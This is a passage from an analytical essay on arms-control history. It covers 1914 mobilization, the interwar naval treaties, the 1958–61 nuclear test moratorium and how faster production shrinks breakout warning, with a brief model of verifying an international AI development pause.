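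More recent books have shifted attention away from Germany. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark argued that Russia's early measures made a general war much more likely. Stevenson considers the arms race necessary for the war and important to its timing, but not sufficient to explain it. That seems right, and it gives railway schedules a smaller role than Taylor did. The schedules limited what leaders could do after July 30, but governments had already made the riskiest decisions by then.

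### What carries over to rearmament

In 1914, governments were assembling existing armies. The men were trained, the guns were in depots, and staff officers knew roughly how many days each step would take. A state that rearms has to make its weapons first, and even its own government may not know when they will be ready, as the American pit program shows.

Two disarmed sides could not attack each other on the first day with weapons they had yet to build, so diplomats would have some time that they lacked in 1914. Three weeks, the fast rearmament time used earlier, is longer than the period from the Austrian ultimatum to the British declaration of war. But diplomats could use that time only if someone noticed the rearmament quickly. Governments detected mobilization within a day or two in 1914, whereas detection took eight weeks in the earlier example with fast factories.

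Rearmament in automated factories would also be easier to hide than a mobilization. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), compares the railways of 1914 with cyber weapons. Everyone could see railways, measure their capacity and tell when they were carrying an army, whereas computer programs can switch between civilian and military uses unseen. General-purpose factories would fall in between, since rivals could see the buildings but not what was being made inside. Russia started early in 1914 partly because it feared that its rivals would start in secret, which they could not really have done. That fear would be more justified with automated factories.

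Van Evera's argument about the offensive also applies to rearmament, since a short lead matters little if the first weapons are mainly useful for defense. In 1914 most generals misjudged whether their weapons favored attack or defense. Those who design and buy new kinds of weapons might make the same mistake, since the weapons would be untested in a large war.

The closest parallel to rearmament is Russia's Great Programme, because it would have created new forces. Germany feared those forces three years before they were due. Part of the danger came from railways, which also carry civilian trains. The equivalent for automated industry would be the dangerous period described earlier, when one state is building its factories and its rival is not.

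An arms race does not have to end in war. Stevenson compares 1914 with two earlier races on land. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, generals on both sides told their governments that the moment was favorable, and the Prussians expected France to grow stronger if Prussia waited. Between 1887 and 1893, Europe's armies raced again. France adopted a new repeating rifle in 1886, Germany and Austria-Hungary had their own by 1888, and the race ended with larger forces in a fairly stable balance. Stevenson concludes that the dangerous time is when one side is about to overtake the other. Rivals that built automated industry at a similar pace might avoid such a moment, even if both could eventually rearm quickly.

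## Interwar naval treaties and shipyard capacity

After the First World War, the largest naval powers agreed to stop racing to build battleships. They signed three treaties between 1922 and 1936 that limited their fleets, but they kept the shipyards that could have restarted the race. The treaties are the best historical test of whether an arms limit can hold among states that could still build what it forbids.

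### What the treaties limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, mostly for Britain, France and Italy, none of the five countries could begin building a new capital ship until November 1931. The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

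The London Treaty of 1930 extended this pause to the end of 1936. It also limited smaller warships, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
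| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no limit | no limit |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no limit | no limit |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no limit | no limit |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no limit | no limit |
| Total | 1,186,200 | 1,201,700 | 763,050 | | |

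The interwar naval treaties allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships and carriers, and about 70 percent in smaller types. The 1930 treaty also removed nine capital ships from service, leaving the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with nine.

The 1930 treaty had an escalator clause that let a party exceed its limits if it felt threatened by shipbuilding in a country outside the agreement. The other parties could then increase their own tonnage in proportion.

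Only the United States, Britain and France signed the London Treaty of March 1936, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept only those on individual ships. Capital ships could have guns of up to 14 inches, or 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the smaller size by April 1937. Each party had to announce its building program every year and give details of each ship at least four months before laying it down. Under a new escalator clause, a party could depart from the limits three months after notifying the others, and they would negotiate in the meantime. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that it was regrettable but unavoidable that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not cut total tonnage.

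### Why the limits were easy to check

The treaties provided for no inspectors. Governments told each other the size of each new capital ship and when they authorized it, laid it down and finished it. This worked because battleships took years to build and only a few large yards could build them. The Washington Treaty's schedule for replacing British ships had two ships being laid down in 1934 and completed in 1937. Even a rival that took a year to notice such a ship would have had two years of warning.

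The treaty also made scrapping hard to reverse. Within six months a government had to remove a condemned ship's guns, turrets and ammunition, and within 18 months it had to sink the ship or break it up. Breaking up included destroying or removing the engines, boilers, armor and hull plating, so a government that wanted the ship back would have had to build a new one. The 1930 treaty let Japan keep one battleship, the *Hiei*, for training if it removed a turret, much of the side armor and many of the boilers. Once the limits had expired, Japan rebuilt the *Hiei* as a battleship, and it fought in the Second World War.

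Other clauses covered shipyard capacity used for foreign orders. A signatory could not build oversized warships for a country outside the treaty, or transfer its own ships to another navy. If it went to war, it could not use warships its yards were building for another country.

A ship's tonnage was harder to check than its existence, because observers could not determine it exactly by looking at a hull on a slipway. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that the democracies had no solid evidence that others were cheating and relied on the escalator clause as a hedge.

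### Ships designed to become carriers

The negotiators of 1922 saw that civilian ships could become warships. Article XIV banned peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The 1936 treaty repeated the ban.

Japan found two ways to prepare for conversion. The first used naval support ships, which Article XIV did not cover. In 1933 the navy laid down the *Taigei*, a submarine supply ship designed for later conversion to an aircraft carrier. The conversion began in December 1941 and took almost a year, and the ship rejoined the fleet as the light carrier *Ryūhō* in November 1942.

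The second way used passenger liners. The navy paid 60 percent of the cost of two fast liners, the *Izumo Maru* and *Kashiwara Maru*, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog. Their designs included a double hull to protect against torpedoes, many watertight compartments, and extra space for fuel and electric cables. History of War's *Junyo (or Hiyo) class aircraft carriers* reports that Japan laid down both in 1939 and that the navy requisitioned them in February 1941, before either was launched.

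The *Kashiwara Maru* entered service as the carrier *Jun'yō* in May 1942, 15 months after the navy took it over and about three years after work on the liner began. Preparation therefore more than halved the time from decision to finished carrier. The ship was slower than a purpose-built fleet carrier and had little armor, but it could operate more than 40 aircraft. Together the two liners added about 47,500 tons of carriers, nearly 60 percent of Japan's old treaty limit.

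The blog describes this program as a way around the treaty limits. That may be true of the *Taigei*, but the Washington Treaty had expired before Japan laid down the liners. Another article on Weapons and Warfare says planning for the liners began after Japan had left the treaty system, because Japanese leaders expected American industry to outbuild them in a long war.

Rivals would have had trouble recognizing such preparations even while the ban applied. An American diplomatic report published by the Office of the Historian forecast that Japanese subsidies would support 50,000 gross tons of new merchant ships in 1935–36 and discussed which shipping lines would gain. Many governments subsidized shipping for commercial reasons, and a subsidy alone doesn't show whether a liner's deck is strong enough for aircraft.

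### What the pause did to British shipyards

Britain canceled four battlecruisers after the Washington conference. The value of the Admiralty's warship construction fell from £11.8 million to £0.7 million, and private yards launched no warships from 1921 to 1924. Yards that had expanded before and during the war now had expensive equipment and little work for it.

In 1926 Charles Ammon, a member of Parliament, pointed out that Britain had five armor plants and that one could make all the armor its cruisers would need until 1931. He asked what the government was doing to keep the others and their technical staff. According to Hansard (1926), the record of parliamentary debates, each maker received a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of producing small quantities. The government also paid armor makers £89,997 in 1928–29 to maintain capacity (Hansard, 1929).

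In 1926, 15 British shipbuilding firms secretly formed a cartel that shared out destroyer orders and agreed on prices. It helped keep warship builders in business at the taxpayer's expense. When Britain later ordered its first two new battleships, the tenders for hull and machinery differed by only £6,000 on a price of over £3.5 million.

From 1930 an industry-backed company bought surplus British shipyards and resold the sites under legal conditions that banned shipbuilding there. Its first purchase was the Beardmore yard on the Clyde, which had launched four battleships between 1906 and 1919. By 1938 the scheme had removed about a third of Britain's shipbuilding capacity, mostly in merchant yards.

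The treaties were only one cause of the decline. Demand for merchant ships also collapsed, first in 1920 and again after 1929. But Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, considers the shortage of naval orders the main reason that the Clyde's warship builders were in severe financial trouble by 1931. He doubts that many would have survived if rearmament had not been coming.

When Britain rearmed, it ran short of skilled workers. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, cites a 1936 survey by the industrialist Lord Weir, which found that few slipways were empty and that shipyards were using nearly all their skilled labor. Firms had waited for orders before taking on apprentices. Government committees had studied these shortages for years, but ministers did little about them. Miller concludes that British warships cost more and took longer to build than they needed to. By 1937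 heavy guns and armor plate were also bottlenecks. The government had paid to keep armor plants open, but, as with American plutonium core production, this did not ensure that they could expand quickly.

### Japan's exit and the race that followed

Japan left the treaties by giving notice, as the Washington Treaty allowed. The Japanese dates in the table come from a list of court exhibits in Cultural Japan, a digital archive. The American tonnages come from the laws, as printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Expansion Act, 14 June 1940* (1940) and *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940).

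| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 29, 1934 | Japan gives two years' notice that it will leave the Washington Treaty |
| January 15, 1936 | Japan walks out of the London naval conference |
| December 31, 1936 | The tonnage limits and the pause in building capital ships end |
| March 27, 1937 | Japan refuses to limit its battleships to 14-inch guns |
| February 5–12, 1938 | Britain, the United States and France ask for Japan's building plans, and Japan refuses |
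| May 17, 1938 | Congress authorizes about 20 percent more tonnage |
| June 14, 1940 | Congress authorizes another 167,000 tons |
| July 19, 1940 | Congress authorizes another 1,325,000 tons |

On January 1, 1937, Britain became the first country to lay down a new battleship after the limits expired. The next table shows how many battleships each of the three main naval powers laid down in 1937 and 1938.

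| | Britain | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships laid down, 1937–38 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total design tonnage | 175,000 | over 120,000 | 70,000 |
| First ship laid down | January 1937 | November 1937 | October 1937 |
| First ship in service | October 1940 | December 1941 | April 1941 |

Japan's battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* were each almost twice the size the treaties had allowed and carried 18-inch guns. Foreign governments knew that Japan was building battleships but not how large they were. In June 1938, less than five months after Japan refused to share its plans, the three remaining treaty powers used the escalator clause to raise their limit to 45,000 tons.

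Japan gained little from leaving the naval treaties first. The *Yamato* entered service seven years after Japan gave notice, and nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then Britain and the United States also had new battleships. Britain was building many other ships too, and had about 545,000 tons of naval vessels under construction at the end of 1938.

The American response came late but was enormous. The law of July 1940 added more tonnage than the treaties had allowed the whole US Navy, and about 1.7 times Japan's total allowance. It included 385,000 tons of capital ships and 200,000 tons of carriers. GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, an American account from 1944, calls it the largest single building program that any country had undertaken. Congress was responding to events in Europe as well as to Japan. Germany had just defeated France, and American planners feared losing the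 protection of the British navy.

Ships that took three years to build would not be ready until about 1943. Japan attacked in December 1941, while its navy was still strong compared with the American fleet in the Pacific. This fits the bargaining models, in which a state with a temporary lead may fight before its rival catches up. Japan had other reasons for war, including the American oil embargo and its long campaign in China, so the shipbuilding gap can explain the timing of the attack better than the decision to go to war.

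### Did the treaties keep the peace?

Defenders of the treaties can point to 15 years in which the United States and Japan laid down no new battleships. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* argues that the Washington conference gave diplomacy a new basis after the First World War had destroyed the old one. At the conference, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made each less able to attack the others from close by.

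Skeptics reply that the treaty only recorded the existing balance. The lists of ships that each country kept give this some support. Japan's totaled 301,320 tons and America's 500,650, so Japan already had 60 percent of the American tonnage. Governments also had their own reasons to spend less. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes Americans who wanted the money for projects at home and Japanese moderates who feared that a race would overburden their economy.

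The balance of 1922 would not have lasted without a treaty, because the United States, Britain and Japan all had more capital ships planned or under construction. Each might have preferred to save the money, but only if the others stopped too. The treaty let them all stop, and long building times made stopping safe. But the treaty would last only while governments wanted it. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in 1934 its leaders no longer accepted a navy smaller than Britain's or America's.

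The evidence only partly supports the third view, that the treaties weakened the countries that obeyed them. Britain lost yards and skilled workers, and it designed its new battleships with 14-inch guns while Japan was planning 18-inch ones. The ban on new Pacific bases also left American positions such as Guam poorly defended. But Japan also obeyed the main limits until they expired, and after 1936 the tightest constraint on Britain was its budget. In early 1938 the cabinet limited the navy to £410 million over three years, well short of what the Admiralty wanted. The chancellor argued that the Admiralty's requests exceeded what industry could build, so the earlier loss of capacity also strengthened the case for spending less.

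The treaties probably stopped a battleship race that nobody could afford, with real but limited harm to British industry. The evidence that they prevented a war is much weaker, because none of the naval powers seems to have been close to fighting another in the 1920s.

### If a warship took three weeks to build

The treaties' procedures depended on slow shipyards. Suppose a country secretly starts building a forbidden ship, and its rival notices after two weeks, then spends 13 weeks consulting its partners, roughly the period in the 1936 escalator clause. Both countries have one slipway and build equally fast.

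| | Three years per ship | Three weeks per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat's first ship is ready | week 156 | week 3 |
| Rival decides to respond | week 15 | week 15 |
| Rival's first ship is ready | week 171 | week 18 |
| Cheat's lead | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Ships the cheat has finished before the rival's first | 1 | 5 |

With fast yards, the rival loses its warning, as it did with fast factories in the earlier example. Slow yards gave it 141 weeks. Even honest reporting would come too late, because the 1930 treaty gave governments a month after laying down a cruiser or destroyer to report it. The 1936 rule requiring four months' notice before laying down a ship would still help if every government obeyed it.

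With automated shipyards, Japan's legal exit from the treaties would also have been more dangerous. When the limits expired in December 1936, Japan could have had a new battle fleet by early 1937, whereas its first new battleship actually entered service in late 1941. Its rivals would have had little warning beyond the two years' notice, although they could have used that time to prepare their own yards.

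Fast yards would have helped the United States even more, provided it had enough steel, armor and guns. The ships Congress authorized in July 1940 could have been ready long before December 1941, and Japan would have had no favorable period to attack. Japan's best chance would have come in the first weeks of a race, before American industry had fully converted.

Training crews would have become the slowest step. The *Jun'yō* needed about 1,200 men, and sailors and pilots take far longer than three weeks to train. A government that wanted to use a new fleet at once would have had to train thousands of extra sailors in advance, and its rivals might have noticed. Uncrewed ships would remove most of that delay.

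## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Under the naval treaties, rivals had years of warning because a battleship took years to build. A pause in nuclear testing gives far less warning, since a country with a bomb, a test site and a trained crew can test within days of deciding to. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began such a pause in late 1958, with no treaty and no inspectors. It lasted almost three years and ended on less than two days' notice.

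### A pause without a treaty

Weapons designers test bombs to find out whether new designs work. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

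On August 22, the day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too, while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. All three countries rushed through final tests before the talks opened on October 31, and the Soviet Union kept testing until November 3. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium, as John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, notes in his foreword to the official American history, Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. The pause therefore rested on separate national statements, and each government could withdraw its own.

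Those statements left plenty of room to resume testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States "free" to test again, though it would hold off voluntarily while it sought a treaty. Britain wanted a firmer commitment and favored a three-year halt to underground tests. Khrushchev said in June 1961 that the Soviet Union would test as soon as the United States did, and Time's *Russia* reported that he had vowed for months not to resume first.

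### Watching for secret tests

American officials worried mainly that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground. The physicist Albert Latter had proposed hiding a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity that would muffle the shock. In 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton bomb might then look like a half-kiloton one. Another expert doubted anyone would bother, since hiding even a 10-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic meters.

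The United States also asked for more inspections because it overestimated how many small Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, an error that secrecy hid for years. In 1960 the Americans and British wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told President Kennedy that catching a small secret test would be a "matter of luck". The CIA's *Search for Indications of Nuclear Testing in Areas of Seismic Events* shows that photo analysts were still looking for such tests in the Soviet Union and China that year.

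Foster writes that neither country tested between November 1958 and September 1961. If so, the inspections that the diplomats argued about would have found no tests. The pause covered only explosions, so each side remained free to prepare for its next test.

### How the pause ended

*An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that on July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that testing would resume that autumn. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, Khrushchev told him not to meddle in politics. Khrushchev later said that the military and the scientists had pressed him to resume. He also wanted to look tough in the crisis over West Berlin, and the Soviet Union had conducted fewer tests than the United States. A Soviet diplomat counted 70 Soviet tests against more than a hundred American ones, though the real American total was closer to 200.

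Kennedy's own military put similar pressure on him. A panel of scientists told him in July that there was no urgent need to test, and on July 27 he decided to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962". Khrushchev had briefed his scientists 17 days earlier. The White House did not ask the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American weapons, for a standby plan until August 8, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*.

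The Soviet Union announced its decision at 7 p.m. Washington time on August 30. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, but the warning was probably short, since the White House did not reply until about 9 p.m. The first Soviet bomb exploded on September 1. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once, and analysts guessed that afternoon that its yield was about 150 kilotons.

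Over the next 65 days the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests by Foster's count, or one every 35 hours. Fourteen exceeded a megaton (a thousand kilotons). The largest, on October 30, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Soviet scientists built it in 16 weeks, using a more efficient warhead design from 1958 and a giant bomb casing left in storage from a project canceled years earlier.

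Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing on September 5, after the third Soviet test. He wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, which officials by then estimated at 100 kilotons. The commission could not arrange a large test in time, and the bomb it exploded on September 15 yielded 2.6 kilotons.

Atmospheric tests took much longer to prepare. Kennedy ordered preparations on November 2, but American planes and crews needed a base in the Pacific. Britain controlled the best site, Christmas Island, and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed to lend it only after long discussion. The series ran from April 25 to November 3, 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

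### What American intelligence saw

*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), a declassified estimate dated September 7, says preparations at Soviet test sites had been under way "for many months". Analysts thought Soviet leaders had made the final decision to resume testing "probably in late July", about two weeks after the Kremlin meeting that Wellerstein describes. They called the earlier site work "contingent", meaning that the Soviet Union had been preparing in case it chose to test.

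The estimate dates from a week after the first explosion, so it does not show when analysts first noticed the work or whether anyone warned Kennedy. Even an early sighting would have been hard to interpret, because a country preparing a site as a precaution does much the same work as one that has decided to test, and Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first. The analysts noted that the Soviet Union had lost interest in the treaty talks that spring, which in hindsight was a useful clue.

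### Preparation and speed

After the Soviet Union resumed, the United States took very different times to carry out its two kinds of test.

| | Soviet tests | American underground tests | American atmospheric tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's order | July 10, 1961, at the latest | September 5, 1961 | November 2, 1961 (to prepare) |
| First test | September 1, 1961 | September 15, 1961 | April 25, 1962 |
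| Days from order to test | 53 | 10 | 174 |
| Days behind the first Soviet test | | 14 | 236 |

The United States was faster than the Soviet Union from order to explosion, at least for one small underground test. It had the bombs, the scientists and a site in Nevada. But during the three-year pause it had dismantled most of its testing equipment and organization in Nevada and the Pacific. The task force that ran the Pacific tests weakened from 1959 and had ended by 1961. Foster calls the return to testing "technically agonizing" and very costly. The Soviet Union had kept its preparations going, so it could begin with a long series of large explosions while the United States managed one small test.

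Hidden preparation therefore explains much of the Soviet lead, and American hesitation explains much of the rest. Of the 236-day gap in atmospheric tests, 62 days passed before Kennedy ordered preparations and 174 after. If the United States could have prepared in three weeks, as automated industry might allow, the gap would have been 83 days. Three quarters of that would have been spent deciding, which the lead formula counts as part of the detection delay. Politics also caused some of the 174-day delay. Kennedy did not give final approval until April 18, and he and Macmillan made a last attempt at a treaty that month.

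The Soviet announcement gave almost no warning, but preparations had taken months, which left time to detect them. Faster preparation would remove most of that time, as fast factories did in the earlier example.

### What the lead was worth

The Soviet lead in testing did not produce a comparable lead in usable weapons. According to the September estimate, it was very unlikely that new designs could reach Soviet forces within a few months. On September 14 American military planners remarked that Khrushchev must know the United States could "knock Russia `off the map'". The Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, which mattered more than the yield of its bombs.

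Officials in Washington grew more pessimistic as the results came in. Time's *The Atom* reported that a secret assessment, based partly on a committee under the physicist Hans Bethe, concluded that the Soviet Union had made very large gains. In December, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but warned that it could lose this in two or three years without atmospheric tests of its own. They worried most about defense against missiles. But a review in April 1962 found that a Soviet missile defense could protect little more than key centers such as Moscow, and that decoys could defeat it. By July, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was arguing that a complete test ban would probably favor the United States, because it was ahead.

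Historians differ more about the 50-megaton bomb. Many people in the United States and the Soviet Union dismissed it as a stunt. Wellerstein argues that the Kennedy administration took it more seriously in private than in public, and that it may have influenced later Soviet weapons more than people thought. But he also presents the episode as a warning about dangerous and pointless competition.

The stakes were low partly because both sides kept large and growing arsenals throughout, so a 34-week lead in testing changed the balance only slightly. The same lead in rebuilding a banned arsenal would leave one side with the only weapons.

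CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American research institute's study of great-power cooperation, classes the moratorium as partly successful before it failed. That seems fair, since Wellerstein notes that it slowed warhead innovation on both sides, and nobody has shown that either one cheated. The pause held for almost three years because neither government wanted to be blamed for ending it. It failed once Khrushchev thought the benefits of resuming tests outweighed the blame.

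The American response in September 1961 was quick partly because nobody had to argue about whether the Soviet Union had tested. A violation of a pause in weapons production would not give as clear a signal.

### The safeguards of 1963

Kennedy said the Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing while it was still negotiating, and that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault". That lesson shaped the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on August 5, 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the parties still couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans and British had lowered their demand to eight to ten inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three, and later none. Each country could monitor the other bans with its own sensors, without inspectors.

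The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that became known as the safeguards:

- an active program of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume the banned kinds of test quickly
- better means of detecting foreign tests

The readiness program, Safeguard C, made the Soviet method official American policy, and the United States pursued it openly. Officials responsible for the program asked William Ogle, who had helped run the Pacific tests, to write his history so that future planners would know how the country had restarted testing. Underground testing kept many of the same people and skills in use, but by 1985 Foster judged that it sustained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require.

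The treaty also allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if events threatened its supreme interests. That was much more notice than the Soviet Union had given in 1961, though only if a government complied.

### Test readiness in 2026

The United States stopped underground testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests of all kinds. It has since aimed to be able to resume within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). In 1961 it resumed testing ten days after the decision. The two times are not directly comparable, because a modern test meant to yield useful data needs far more instruments than the hurried shot of September 1961. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* puts the time needed for a simple test at six to ten months. In TWZ's *Experts Explain How Reviving Nuclear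 Weapons Tests Would Actually Happen*, the nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen said 18 months was the likely minimum for an explosive test.

A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that satisfying environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than the technical work needed to resume American nuclear testing. A president could waive those rules by declaring an emergency, so the country may be able to test sooner than the official readiness time suggests. The government must also maintain testing skills, but it has not funded test readiness as its own program since 2010. It relies instead on related work such as "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction.

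In late October 2025 President Trump said he wanted to test nuclear weapons on an "equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Wright said this did not mean nuclear explosions (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). In May 2026 Wright said again that the country did not need them, but he acknowledged that the president could still order one (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

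In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. In November 2025 President Putin said that Russia did not plan to abandon its commitments under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (Taisiya Zakharova, 2026). Two months later the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing might resume around the world, according to *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (Moscow 24, 2026).

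China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American reports say it may be preparing to use its Lop Nur test site year-round. They also question whether Russia and China have kept to a zero-yield standard. Neither country publishes a readiness time that outsiders could compare with the American one.

American worries about muffled tests have also returned. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the blast imitated a bomb set off in a cavity to muffle it, a method Latter proposed in the 1950s. Trevithick connects the blast to allegations that China has been testing this way.

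Several experts think an American test would mostly help Russia and China, which have more to learn from new tests because the United States has run far more and has better simulations (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). The same reasoning applied in 1961, when the Soviet Union, which had run fewer tests than the United States, broke the moratorium. The Arms Control Association (2025) expects that one American test would lead other countries to test too.

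Readiness to test can now look like a threat. Zakharova objected to the start of American preparations before any explosion had taken place, and American officials point to activity at Lop Nur in much the same way. In October 2026 the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. If those visits included test sites, inspectors could look for the drilling and cabling that come before an underground test, but they might still struggle to tell a site being kept ready from one about to be used.

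## Limits on stockpiles and limits on factories

Most arms treaties limit how many weapons a state may own, not how many it could make. The naval powers could accept such limits between the wars because battleships took years to build. A simple ratio measures how far faster production weakens a limit:

$$\text{breakout ratio} = \frac{\text{production rate}\times\text{delay}}{\text{permitted stockpile}}$$

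Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles and the detection delay, *d*, is 13 weeks. A side that cheats by making 50 a year adds about 12 in that time, so the breakout ratio is about 1 percent. At 1,000 a month, it adds 3,000, and the ratio is about 300 percent.

| Output | Delay | Limit | Extra missiles | Breakout ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | 13 weeks | 1,000 | 12 | about 1% |
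| 1,000 a month | 13 weeks | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300% |
| 1,000 a month | 13 weeks | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 a month | 3 days | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The last two rows show two ways to restore the margin. A higher limit makes the same amount of cheating matter less, but a treaty that allows 30,000 missiles would constrain little. Faster detection lets arsenals stay small, but three days would have to be enough time to decide how to respond as well as to discover the violation. In 1961, Kennedy took 62 days to order preparations for atmospheric tests after a Soviet explosion that nobody disputed.

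If the victim's factories are as fast as the cheat's, the head start matters less over time. In the second row, the cheat's advantage falls from 4:1 to about 1.2:1 within a year of the victim's response, so the dangerous period is the first few months. A total ban is the hardest case because, as Kahn argued, even a few hidden weapons give the cheat a monopoly.

### When a violation matters

No inspectorate can catch every violation, so governments ask whether they would catch the cheating that matters. The physicist Allan Krass asked in a 1985 book how much verification is enough and how much evasion would be militarily significant. The Reagan administration raised the American standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, which meant more on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

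Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators, gave the usual definition of effective verification, which is that the United States should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to spot patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

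Nitze's test depends on the victim's forces as much as on the inspectors. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START even if it tried, according to Fox News (2015). His judgment did not rely on catching every extra warhead, because the United States could respond by putting its submarines and bombers on higher alert and loading them with more warheads. New START also capped launchers that were not deployed to prevent a quick expansion, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Each side could deploy 700 launchers and own 800, so it could add only 100, or 14 percent, at short notice. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, still called the opportunity for rapid breakout a key flaw.

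Gates's answer suits nuclear weapons, but numbers matter more for drones and conventional missiles. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength rises with the square of its size, so a side four times as large is 16 times as strong.

The margin can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that pause their AI development while their stocks of computer chips keep growing. If the lagging country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. With Gan's invented payoffs, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring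 only through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

The same thing would happen to a missile limit if civilian industry kept growing. If the output a country could convert to missiles doubled every year, rivals would have to halve the delay every year to keep the breakout ratio constant. A 13-week delay would have to fall to about three weeks after two years.

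Deterring cheating takes less than Nitze demanded. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because a state that is caught ends up in a race it would rather avoid. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Few defense ministers would call that effective verification, even if it deterred a rational opponent.

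### Treaties that limited production

If output is the problem, a treaty could limit the factories. Governments have tried this with guns, missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material.

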